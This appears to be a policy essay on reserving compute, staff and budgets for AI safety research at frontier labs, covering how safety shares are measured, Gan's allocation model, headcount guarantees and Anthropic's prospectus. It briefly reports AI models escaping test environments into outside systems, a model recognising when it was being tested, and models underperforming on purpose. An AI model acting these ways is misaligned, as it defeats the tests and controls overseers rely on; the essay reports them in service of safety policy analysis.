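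The first figure leaves out the compute that serves customers, so safety research's share of all compute would be smaller. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If research and development also took two thirds of the chips in July, safety research had about 4 per cent of all Anthropic's compute, the same share that Dean and Larsen's invented company gives to all its research outside capabilities. The conversion is rough because it applies a six-month split of spending to one week of chip-hours.

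If AI-driven research is part of the research and development total, it can make up no more than half of that total, because 12 per cent of anything larger would exceed the 6 per cent that safety received overall. If it used a quarter of the compute, safety's share of the remaining three quarters was 4 per cent. Safety therefore received a larger share of the compute where AI systems did the work than where people did. That might mean that Anthropic was deliberately handing safety questions to its models. It might equally mean that safety projects are easier to hand over, or that one large automated project happened to be running that week.

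A single week's figure can't distinguish between these explanations, and it is even weaker evidence that the safety share is protected. If one company gives safety 6 per cent of its research compute every week, and another gives 2 per cent in three weeks out of four and 6 per cent in the fourth, both can publish a sample week at 6 per cent, though the second averages only 3. A company that chooses the week after seeing its figures can pick the highest one. Having an outsider pick the week at random, or setting it in advance by rule, would prevent this with little effort.

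The July figure alone can't show whether the share held as revenue grew. An outsider would also need the same measurement from before the growth, for example from early 2025. If safety had 6 per cent of research compute at both dates, the company kept the share steady despite a much stronger temptation to cut it. If safety had 15 per cent at the earlier date, more than half of its share had gone to customers or capability research.

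A safety team's share of compute can also fall without leaving researchers with less to use. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, so a team whose share dropped from 6 to 3 per cent over that time would have as much compute as before. It would still have less relative to capability research, which matters if the problems it studies grow with the models. Reports need to give total compute alongside percentages, in H100 equivalents or another stated unit, so that readers can tell a cut from slower growth.

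Despite these limits, Anthropic's figure specifies a use, a total and a week, which is more than OpenAI gave the senators in 2024. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that the metric could help to pace the frontier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure indicates progress in capability, but it doesn't show how much compute went to safety. A percentage from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would be comparable with Anthropic's only if it also covered research and development compute and used the same definition of safety.

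Competition for staff might push companies to publish such figures. Larsen and Dean hope that verified disclosures will set off a "race to the top". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how that can work in an essay quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi objects that recruits may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. A published safety share would be especially vulnerable to this problem, since a company can raise the number by changing its definition and recruits would have no way to notice.

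### Monitoring counted as safety

A company's safety share can depend heavily on what it counts as safety. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI described the system after models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Constantin reports that the monitoring covers OpenAI's riskiest work and won't appear on customers' bills. OpenAI is bearing a real cost for safety, but the compute goes to watching existing models, and the company would spend it the same way if nobody there were studying how to control future ones.

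To see the effect on a published share, suppose the invented company in Dean and Larsen's example applies monitoring of this kind to all its capability research and takes the compute from that research's 64 units, leaving 53.3 for the research and 10.7 for monitoring it. The company could already claim 8 per cent for safety by adding its other research to its safeguard classifiers. Counting the monitoring as safety too, it could claim 18.7 per cent. It would then meet a promise of 15 per cent that it had previously missed, although the researchers working on speculative questions would have the same 4 units as before, or fewer.

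Monitoring compute also grows with capability research. At this company, every additional 100 chip-hours of capability research would add 20 chip-hours of monitoring, so the compute counted as safety would rise in proportion however fast managers expanded capability research. That total therefore can't be used to detect whether speculative research is being squeezed.

Under Dean and Larsen's categories, an accountant could defend counting the monitoring as either safety or capability research. They describe safeguard classifiers as checking for misuse, which suggests harm by customers rather than models escaping from a test. They count internal use of a model as safety when it has no significant effect on capability, and a monitor seems to qualify. But they also count internal use "in service of" capability research as capability research, and a company that cannot safely train a model without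 a monitor is running the monitor in order to train the model.

If a company reported monitoring, pre-release tests and speculative research on separate lines, the argument would be unnecessary. Researchers can sometimes study the misbehaviour that monitoring catches, and the company could report that work under research when someone does it.

### Research that makes models safer and more capable

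Spillover is the hardest problem in deciding what counts as safety work, because it remains even when everyone is honest. An auditor who reads the code can discover that a supposed safety project is really an attempt to build a better product, but no inspection will settle how to classify a project whose researchers sincerely want safer models and whose method also makes models more useful.

Experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one are hard to classify, because a company could also use a successful method to train its next product with less human labour. If the company classifies an experiment at the start, it has to guess, because nobody knows yet whether the method will work and so how much spillover there will be. If it waits for the result, it will reclassify successful safety research as capability research and count only the failures as safety, so the safety team's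 reported share will fall whenever the team discovers something useful.

Dean and Larsen count compute as capability research if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. Elsewhere they describe the remaining research as having "minimal" effects on capability, which is a looser standard because it allows small positive effects. They say the exact definition isn't very important as long as companies can't use the exempt compute in ways that do much for capability. That is reasonable for a cap on capability research, but the definition matters more when measuring a small safety share. If the disputed work uses 3 per cent of compute, reclassifying it changes a 64 per cent capability share to 61 or 67 per cent, but changes a 4 per cent safety share to 7 or 1 per cent.

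Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend the same bias. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than fail to count capability research, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. They exempt both narrow safety activities and narrow product development, so a company's figure for research outside capabilities could rise because it did more product development. If the boundary proves too hard to enforce, they suggest that the rules could drop either exemption or both. Dropping the safety exemption would make auditing easier and the cap harder to evade, but the disclosure would no longer contain a safety share, because safety research would be counted in the capability total.

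The strict rule is administratively convenient, but the better reason to use it for ring-fencing is that it concentrates the reserve on work that has no commercial sponsor. However, researchers may steer away from promising ideas to keep their projects eligible. A company could reduce this problem by reporting mixed work separately. If 4 per cent of its compute went to safety research with little spillover and 10 per cent to mixed research, outsiders would know that its safety share was between 4 and 14 per cent, and could hold it to a promise of 4 per cent.

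## How large a share, and who gives up the compute

A promise of 4 per cent would be less than outsiders have asked for. Their proposals range from 5 per cent of a company's compute to a third of its research budget. They also differ on whether paying customers or the researchers building more capable models should give up the compute.

The highest figure comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who in 2024 called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan. In Gan's starting allocation, capability and safety research together take 55 per cent of compute, so a third of that would be about 18 per cent of all compute. Anthropic's 6 per cent of research and development compute in its sample week was less than a fifth of what Bengio and colleagues wanted, though their category of safety and ethical use is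 broader than speculative research.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a law requiring each company to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. The project offers these minimums as examples and doesn't derive them. The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough that little harm would follow if companies used all of it for capability research instead, and would rise once the rules seemed to work.

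The company would also have to publish the results of its safety research and most of the code. If it used this compute to improve its models, it would then bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers may avoid experimenting on the company's latest code, because publication would reveal it, and this may make their work less relevant. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety non-profits.

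The AI Futures Project's minimums would give customers 25 percentage points more of the compute than Gan's starting allocation, and safety 20 points more. All 45 points would come from capability research. Dean and Larsen illustrate a milder version in which capability research keeps 20 per cent and customers get 51 per cent. Both plans are meant to slow AI development, so taking compute from capability research is part of the purpose.

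### The comparison with nuclear plants

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous ptd (2026), gives more of an argument for its figure of 25 per cent. It calls for companies to give safety that share of compute by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score, and to keep raising the share as models improve. The figure comes from nuclear power, where ptd says safety often takes 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost, even on low estimates.

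ptd derives the score of 205 by comparing the damage from Chernobyl with the damage from an AI attack. ptd puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion, and that of the most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. In the past, the length of task that models could complete doubled with each 5-point rise on the index, and ptd assumes that each such rise also doubles the danger. Going from the hack's cost to Chernobyl's takes about seven or eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points, which gives a score between 203 and 208.

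ptd admits that the doubling assumption is inaccurate, and the result depends heavily on it. If danger doubled every 10 points, the threshold would be about 242. If it doubled every 2.5 points, the threshold would be about 187, much closer to today's models. A single hack is also a weak base for the estimate, because the damage depends on which target the attackers happened to reach as well as on the model.

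The argument for 25 per cent is weaker still. Nuclear regulators specify what a plant must withstand, and the share of its cost that goes to safety depends on meeting those requirements. Nobody can yet specify the equivalent measures for controlling a highly capable AI system, and finding them is a large part of the purpose of speculative safety research. Safety spending in a nuclear plant also buys equipment such as containment structures and back-up cooling. The closest counterparts in an AI company are monitoring and misuse filters, and spending on those could use up the whole share.

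The comparison does suggest that an industry can spend about a quarter of its construction costs on safety and still build things. ptd claims little more than that, calling the figure insufficient but defending it because companies might accept it and it would set a precedent.

### Gan's model of the trade-off

Gan tries to calculate how much risk is removed by giving safety research a certain share of compute, and who should give up that compute. Gan models the period between AI that can automate all software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task. Under the starting allocation, with half of compute in capability research, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The company's compute doubles three times over the period.

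The pace of capability research varies with the square root of the compute it uses. Cutting capability research's share of compute from 50 to 40 per cent therefore slows it by about 11 per cent (√0.8 ≈ 0.894), and the whole period takes about 1.3 months longer. By the same rule, the AI Futures Project's cut from 50 to 5 per cent would slow research to about a third of its former pace.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces every later risk:

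risk per month = (state risk + step risk) × e^(−S).

State risk builds up with every month a dangerous model is in use. Step risk comes from each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slower capability research therefore increases state risk, leaves step risk unchanged, and gives safety researchers more time to learn.

Gan assumes that half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from work such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Nearly tripling that share, from 5 to 14.8 per cent, would therefore speed up learning by only 36 per cent.

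The value of customer services also rises with the square root of their compute, because customers give up their least valuable uses first. If they supply the extra 9.8 points for safety, they lose 22 per cent of their compute but only 11.5 per cent of the value of their services. Gan calls this loss, equal to about two months of average service, the service budget. The results below all use the same budget and keep capability research at 50 per cent. The months are calculated from Gan's formulas.

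| Allocation | Safety share | Customer share | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting allocation | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8% for 12 months, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | over a third, falling to 5% by month 15 | under 17%, rising to 45% | 51.0% |

The AI Futures Project and ptd propose a share of 25 per cent. Under the same formulas, if customers supplied all the extra compute at a constant rate, the risk would fall to about 46 per cent, and customers would lose about a quarter of the value of their services.

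### Why early spending wins

Safety knowledge reduces only the risks that come after it. Suppose a discovery halves the monthly risk from then on. If researchers make it at the start, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 50 per cent. If they make it in month 15, when a quarter of the risk has already passed, it falls only to 58 per cent.

In the first year, however, the loss to customers matters more. The risk still to come falls by only about 12 per cent over those 12 months, while the value customers get from a given share of compute nearly triples because the company has more chips and better models. Customers therefore lose least when the company takes a share from them at the beginning. The two-stage allocation uses about 5 per cent fewer chip-hours for safety than the constant one, yet it leaves the risk 5.5 points lower.

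Part of this advantage comes from a questionable assumption. In Gan's model, learning depends on the share of compute that safety receives, not the amount. A tenth of the company's chips produces as much knowledge in the first month as in the last, even though a tenth is eight times as much computing by then. Gan acknowledges that if the compute-using half of safety research also grew with the square root of total compute, the growth in chips would no longer favour early spending. Rising model quality and the shrinking amount of risk ahead would still favour it.

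The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in the period, when AI systems are smart enough to help with safety research. It criticises constant limits on research compute, including its own, because most of the time they gain comes while AI systems are still weak. When Gan's model also allows cuts to capability research, most of them come at the start, because an early delay postpones every later danger.

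The two positions differ mainly on how much safety researchers will benefit from better models. In Gan's baseline, capability research becomes ten times faster by the end of the period, while the productivity of safety research stays flat. Shifting safety spending later relative to customer use could be worthwhile only if safety research became more than 3.2 times as productive over the period, and even that might not be enough. In Gan's tests, a threefold improvement never reverses the result.

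### When capability research should pay

In Gan's baseline, moving a percentage point of compute to safety removes 25 per cent more risk if it comes from capability research than if it comes from serving customers, because slower progress leaves more time to learn. But slower progress also means that customers wait longer for better models. It also delays the end of the period, when the company no longer needs its capability research chips and may be able to use them to serve customers.

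Gan therefore compares the risk removed per unit of service lost. If all the research chips can serve customers at the end, taking compute from customers removes 0.084 units of risk and taking it from research removes 0.062, so the compute should come from customers. If none of the chips can, taking compute from research removes 0.111 units, so research should give up compute too.

The answer also depends on how much compute capability research already has. Because of the square root, taking a percentage point from a large share slows research less than taking one from a small share. The delay is 0.11 months per point when research has 50 per cent of compute, and 0.09 months when it has 65 per cent. Above a research share of about 64 per cent, the compute for safety should come from capability research even if customers could use every chip that research released. Below about 42 per cent,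 it should come from customers even if they could use none of those chips.

Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, because its accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's estimate for free users and about 4 points for safety lowers that minimum to 62 per cent. The remainder still includes staff use, so Gan concedes that the true share for capability research could be above or below 64 per cent.

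How quickly extra service loses value to customers matters even more. Under Gan's square root, doubling the service raises its value by 41 per cent. If doubling it raised the value by only 19 per cent, the compute should come from research in every case, and the best constant allocation would cut research's share to 38 per cent. If the gain were 68 per cent, the compute should always come from customers. Estimates of short-run demand for AI services suggest that the value of extra service falls quickly, which favours taking compute from research, though customers may respond differently over longer periods.

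Research also becomes the better source of compute once customers have lost about 30 per cent of the value of their services and are down to 22 per cent of the compute. Beyond that, taking another percentage point from customers does more harm than slowing research. A 25 per cent safety share taken entirely from customers would come close to that limit.

### Setting the share before anyone knows what works

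A company might object that it can't sensibly fix a share for speculative research before knowing whether the research will succeed. Gan tests this objection under 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works, comparing one constant allocation that a regulator chooses in advance with the best constant allocation it could have chosen with full knowledge.

In the ten cases without spillover, fixing the allocation in advance raises the risk by at most 0.28 points. The regulator knows from the start how much customers will lose under each allocation, because they lose the same amount whether the research succeeds or fails. If the research is less productive, every allocation does worse, but the best allocation hardly changes.

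Spillover gets customers better service sooner, so they lose less from a given safety share than the regulator expected. With full knowledge, the regulator would have used the difference for more safety. At the baseline budget, if customers can use all the compute released at the end, the mistake adds up to 5.9 points of risk. The regulator would avoid this loss entirely by knowing in advance whether there was spillover, but would not reduce it by knowing whether safety research was unproductive.

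Doubt about whether the research will work is therefore a poor reason to leave its share to managers' discretion, though uncertainty about spillover is a better reason to review the share from time to time. A company could also commit in advance to a share that starts high and falls on a set schedule.

### Limits of the model

Gan's paper is a preprint by a single economist, and its main inputs are judgments about risk. The AI Futures Project gave the 75 per cent figure as an example while describing itself as highly uncertain, and Gan assumed the starting shares. If the risk starts at 25 per cent instead, the best front-loaded allocation lowers it to 13.8 per cent. The comparisons between allocations are therefore more useful than the probabilities, but they don't show that any particular share is enough. In one case where the danger continues after the 18 months, the allocation fixed in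 advance leaves a 99 per cent risk of catastrophe.

The model also assumes a single company with no aims of its own and a regulator that can enforce the allocation. The small loss from a fixed rule is therefore not evidence that a company would keep a voluntary promise.

Front-loading might nevertheless make a voluntary promise easier to keep, because most of the compute would be due while customers value it least and before the temptation to divert it has grown. Under the back-loaded reading of OpenAI's pledge, 16 of the 20 units would fall due in the final year, when that temptation would be greatest.

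### A fixed share or one triggered by capability

A company could also promise a share that takes effect only when its models become dangerous. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour this approach if slowing AI becomes necessary. They would set thresholds for when AI systems that do AI research pose severe risks. Once a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. The company gives up no resources if the danger never arrives, so executives who doubt the danger can more easily agree to the promise.

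The disadvantage is that the compute may arrive too late. According to ptd, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model places AI that outperforms top experts at a score of 210. A threshold of 205 is only one of ptd's doublings earlier, probably near the end of the 18 months Gan models. Gan's best allocations, by contrast, have returned safety to 5 per cent of compute by month 15. A safety team also can't use a sudden fivefold increase in chips unless it already has enough staff and experiments. ptd's wording, "by 205", does allow a company to build up gradually.

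Somebody also has to decide when the models have reached the threshold. Using Epoch's index would give that job to an outside organisation, but a score for public models can miss a stronger model that a company uses internally. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors see evaluations of internal models. It would add private tests that companies can't prepare for, and checks for models that underperform on purpose. But testing has become harder. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that researchers were testing it.

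Companies currently make such decisions mostly themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each stage of development or release. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a board committee can oversee it. Rodriguez reports that the researchers who tested Astra told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A compute trigger with the same exception could fail when competition was strongest.

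A company can also change the rule as it approaches the threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases its security requirements on its models' capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticises the company for weakening one of those requirements at the last minute. He thinks the timing suggests Anthropic was not meeting the original requirement, but acknowledges that outsiders can't tell.

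In August 2026 OpenAI put safety ahead of capability research, pausing frontier training and moving resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The company was reacting to an accident that had already happened, and it decided for itself how to respond and for how long. Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause.

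Outside assessors could make the decision more consistent between companies. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government combine estimates from several assessors who have employee-level access, though it expects companies to press the assessors for favourable findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators similar access, but thezvi writes that the companies have not granted all of it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

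The AI Futures Project also warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached a milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. A company could guard against this by reserving a modest share now and raising it on a set date unless an outside assessor certified that its models were still below the threshold. Slow or inconclusive testing would then leave the safety team with more compute, so the company would have a reason to give the assessor access.

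## Guaranteed staff and separate budgets

In its draft prospectus, Anthropic named money and skilled researchers, as well as chips, as resources that safety research has to compete for. Instead of reserving chips, a company could promise to keep a certain number of people on speculative research, or give the work a budget that other managers cannot spend. Either promise looks simpler than a compute share, because counting posts or dollars requires no conversion ratio, but a company can keep it without the research making any progress.

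### What a headcount guarantee would have to fix

A headcount guarantee is a promise to keep or fund a stated number of research posts for a stated number of years. This section discusses it as a proposal because OpenAI's 2023 pledge specified an amount of compute but not a number of posts, so what happened to that pledge doesn't show how a headcount guarantee would work.

The company would have to choose between guaranteeing posts and guaranteeing jobs for named researchers. If it guarantees jobs for named researchers, the protection ends when they leave. Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI within a year of the pledge. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint.

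If a company guarantees a number of posts, the guarantee still holds when researchers leave, but the company also has to say how long a post may stay empty. Suppose it guarantees 40 posts, researchers stay for two years on average, and managers take six months to replace each one. Each post is filled for 24 months out of every 30, so the team averages 32 people. If managers take a year to replace each researcher, the team averages 27. Unless the guarantee counts filled posts, a company that wants to save money can therefore shrink the team by a third without dismissing anyone.

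The seniority of the guaranteed staff matters too. Forty posts could go to 40 experienced researchers, or to five of them and 35 fellows on temporary contracts. The Superalignment team relied on Sutskever's standing to win its compute, so a guarantee might reserve at least one post for somebody senior enough to take part in allocating the company's compute.

Limits on reassignment are the hardest term to enforce, because a researcher who keeps her title but spends half the year helping with a product launch still fills a guaranteed post. The guarantee therefore has to cover working time, and somebody outside the product teams has to approve any loan of staff. A company could allow loans in an emergency and extend the guarantee to make up the lost time, so borrowing ten people for three months would add 30 person-months of research.

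A fixed number of posts also becomes a smaller share of staff as a company grows. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi, so 40 posts would be about 0.75 per cent of its staff. If its staff doubled, they would be less than 0.4 per cent. A guaranteed percentage would grow with the company, but the company would then have to define its total staff, just as a compute share requires it to define its total compute.

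Keeping people away from product work also becomes more expensive as a company succeeds. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to a Barron's column carried by Mint. An extra engineer would bring in far less than the average, but short-staffed managers will still see a team without deadlines as a source of staff.

Managers could reasonably object that a guarantee might tie them to a failing line of research for years. They can avoid most of this risk by guaranteeing the posts but not the projects, so that researchers can drop ideas that don't work and start others. A quota may also tempt managers to fill posts with whoever is available, and a headcount wouldn't show that this had happened.

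### How many people work on safety

Any guarantee of staff needs a starting headcount, and AI companies don't publish one. When they declined to give figures to the Bloomberg columnist, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. In March 2026 Glass.ai estimated that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, 119 of them at Anthropic. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up less than 3.4 per cent.

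Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined this work broadly, including keeping AI systems secure and trying to stop chatbots from causing psychosis in users. It also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts, participants in bug bounty schemes (which pay people for finding flaws), and some employees with vague titles such as "member of technical staff".

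OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told the columnist the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide their own. Anthropic said safety was embedded across its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

The companies are probably right that the total is too low, since a search of public profiles will miss people whose profiles don't mention safety. The number of people doing speculative research could still be well below 373, because Glass.ai also counted security and product safety work that the companies would pay for anyway. The total depends heavily on the definition of safety work. Field reports about 200 safety staff at OpenAI. If Glass.ai had found that many there, Google DeepMind and xAI would have had only 54 between them in its count.

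Anthropic's reply also points to a difficulty with headcount guarantees. If safety researchers are spread across product teams, the managers of those teams decide from week to week how much safety work the researchers do. A company could guarantee a share of the researchers' time instead. Fifty people spending 40 per cent of their time on speculative research would equal 20 full-time posts. But somebody would have to record the hours, and staff would have to feel free to report when a product launch had taken up that time.

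Companies can move people quickly when they want to. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more than the 119 people Glass.ai had found in all of the company's safety work that March. If all of them counted as safety staff, the total would rise to 269 without adding anyone who studies how to control future models. Anthropic reassigned the engineers under pressure and without a standing guarantee, so managers could move them back in the same way.

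### Posts without chips

A small team can achieve a lot if it has the resources it needs. At Google DeepMind, a core team of roughly a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the work on predicting the shapes of proteins. The company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared a Nobel prize for that work. Safety researchers whose experiments involve training models need chips above all, and a headcount guarantee doesn't provide any.

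Suppose a company guarantees 20 research posts for four years. The researchers work in pairs, and each pair can design, run and analyse one experiment every three months. Each experiment uses 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. To keep all ten pairs busy, the company has to provide 28.8 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 3,300 chips running continuously.

| What the company does | Researchers | Chip-hours a year | Experiments a year | Time between a pair's experiments |
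|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the posts and the compute | 20 | 28.8 million | 40 | 3 months |
| Keeps the posts, cuts compute by 90% | 20 | 2.9 million | 4 | 30 months |
| Cuts half the posts, keeps the compute | 10 | 28.8 million | 20 | 3 months |

A company can keep the posts but cut the compute without breaking its guarantee. Each pair of researchers would then run only one or two experiments in four years. Ten researchers with enough chips would run five times as many experiments as 20 without enough.

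The example overstates the damage to research that needs little compute, such as theory or the study of models already in use. Under Gan's formula, in which half of learning depends on dedicated compute, cutting safety's share by 90 per cent slows learning by about a third (0.5 + 0.5 × √0.1 ≈ 0.66). But the formula describes safety research as a whole, and a team studying how weak models can supervise strong ones would slow down much more because it has to train both.

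Researchers also depend on compute more than they used to, because AI systems now do much of the routine work. According to the Barron's column, Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. That doesn't mean engineers produced 45 times as much research, but a safety researcher with a guaranteed post and no allowance for running models would be working much as engineers did two years earlier, while capability researchers directed AI systems.

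A useful guarantee would therefore fix an amount of compute per researcher. In the example, this is 1.44 million chip-hours a year, or about 164 chips in constant use. The company would have to review the allowance as models grew, because experiments on larger models need more chips. It would also have to keep the guaranteed number of posts, because without that guarantee a per-person allowance would give managers a reason to employ fewer people.

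Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, told a Group of 20 event in September 2026 that finding enough computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. While that remains true, managers have more reason to take a safety team's chips than its staff positions, so a promise to keep those positions protects the resource that is less at risk.

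A downturn would reverse the position. Anthropic has long-term purchase commitments and leases of $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, and about half of that falls due by 2030. The Indian Express reports that the company largely cannot back out of its compute and chip deals. If revenue fell short, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips, so it would look to cut other costs, such as salaries. Chips would be idle, and a safety team could probably have as many as it wanted, but it might have few or no researchers left to use them. A headcount guarantee is most useful in that situation, though a company in serious financial trouble might be unable to honour it unless it had already set the money aside.

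### What a separate budget line does

A budget line gives a team an amount of money for a stated purpose and period. If safety research doesn't have its own line, a manager can shrink it by approving other projects first, and nobody has to record a cut. Cutting a separate line requires someone to take money out of it. How well the line protects the research depends on who can do this mid-year.

In many companies, the board approves an annual budget and lets executives move money within it, so they can spend money planned for safety research on something else. A stricter rule would let executives add to the safety budget freely but require the board's consent to take money out. The board would only have to ask why the company wanted the money back and record the answer, without judging the research itself.

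Even a budget line that nobody can cut before December gives little security to a three-year project. A company could set the budget three years ahead and add another year each time one ended. Managers who lost interest in the research could stop adding years, but the team would have time to finish what it had started.

Annual budgets can also turn a shortage of compute for experiments into a cut in funding. A team that cannot get chips in the spring will have money left in the autumn, and the finance department may conclude that the team needs less next year. Letting the team carry unspent money forward would prevent this.

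The company also has to decide how much compute the safety budget will buy. Suppose a safety team has $60 million for compute and the company charges its own teams $2 per chip-hour. The team can afford 30 million chip-hours, slightly more than the 20 researchers in the earlier example need. If the company instead charged the revenue it could earn by using the chips to serve customers, the price would be about $13.60 per chip-hour, based on Anthropic's average revenue per dollar of serving costs in the first half of 2026. The same budget would then buy 4.4 million chip-hours, enough for six experiments a year instead of 41.

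If the internal price of chips rose with customer demand, a research budget set in money could lose most of its value without being cut. An accountant could defend the higher price, because it reflects what the company gives up by using the chips for research. But a company that wants the budget to protect research has to fix the internal price or state the reserve in chip-hours.

A fixed price doesn't help if the people who schedule the chips have none to spare. The team could use its budget to rent chips from a cloud provider, but a company may be unwilling to let its unreleased models run on machines it doesn't control. Those are often the models that safety researchers most want to study.

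### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement divides its main costs into serving paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. According to Tom's Hardware, the research and development costs are mostly for compute used in training and research, and include the company's own use of Claude. Safety research is not listed separately, and the draft prospectus gave no figure for it.

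Anthropic describes a "fungible pool" of compute, but it could still reserve part of that pool for safety through an internal rule. Investors can't tell whether it has such a rule.

They also couldn't detect a cut in safety research's share of compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. If safety research took 6 per cent in both periods, as Anthropic reported for its sample week, spending on its compute would have grown from $72 million to $356 million. If managers had held that spending at $72 million, its share would have dropped to 1.2 per cent. The totals in the accounts could be the same in both cases.

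Anthropic's warning that safety research competes with model development suggests that managers weigh one against the other when they allocate compute, money and staff. It is weaker evidence about how much the company spends, and it doesn't show that safety research is losing out, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits.

Of the three, money is probably the least scarce. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $19.3 billion in short-term investments and a far larger sum in cash. It could therefore easily promise a separate budget in dollars, but that would do the least to relieve the shortage its own executives describe.

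thezvi thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety in the filing. He reads the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails. Executives who believe that will find it hard to leave researchers or chips on work with no expected payoff. However, companies write prospectuses to attract investors, so Anthropic had a reason to say little about unprofitable spending, whatever its size.

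The omission is still striking in a document that, according to the Barron's column, lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages. The first is the danger that Anthropic's models will behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". An investor who takes that risk seriously would want to know how much the company spends on reducing it, and whether that spending is rising as fast as its spending on more capable models.

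### Grants to outside researchers

A company can protect research money from competing internal demands by giving it to an outside fund. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute that makes grants for alignment research. OpenAI's managers can't take this money back when a product team needs it, as they could with the Superalignment team's compute. But the grants support independent researchers, so they don't pay for work inside OpenAI.

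The sum was also small, worth about $7.5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, it would pay for five of the 1,000-chip experiments described above, with little left for salaries. OpenAI took in that much revenue in less than two hours, on average, in the third quarter of 2026.

Outside grants and internal reserves protect different kinds of work. Independent researchers can pursue ideas that a company's managers dislike and publish results that embarrass the company, but they usually have less access to unreleased models and details of their training. Grants therefore work well for theory or experiments on public models, but they are a poor replacement for a team that works on the company's newest systems.

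### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has set aside far more for public purposes, though on different terms. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would receive 5 per cent of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The filing lists 846,840,960 shares, just under 5 per cent of the total after the public offering, including shares that the company may still have to issue. At the assumed listing price of $74, they would be worth about $62.7 billion, or seven times what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

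The board may also give the fund up to another 2 per cent of the company for each successive 50 per cent rise in the share price. When Anthropic announced the plan, Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* pointed out that the company had not explained the baseline, how it would calculate the milestones, or whether the stake had a ceiling. If the price tripled, for example, the board could make two additions and bring the stake to about 9 per cent if each rise counted from the previous milestone, or make four and reach 13 per cent if each counted from the original price.

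A reserve of shares gains value when the company does well, whereas OpenAI's compute pledge shrank as a fraction of total compute as the company grew. But the extra 2 per cent is at the board's discretion, so only the original stake is a commitment.

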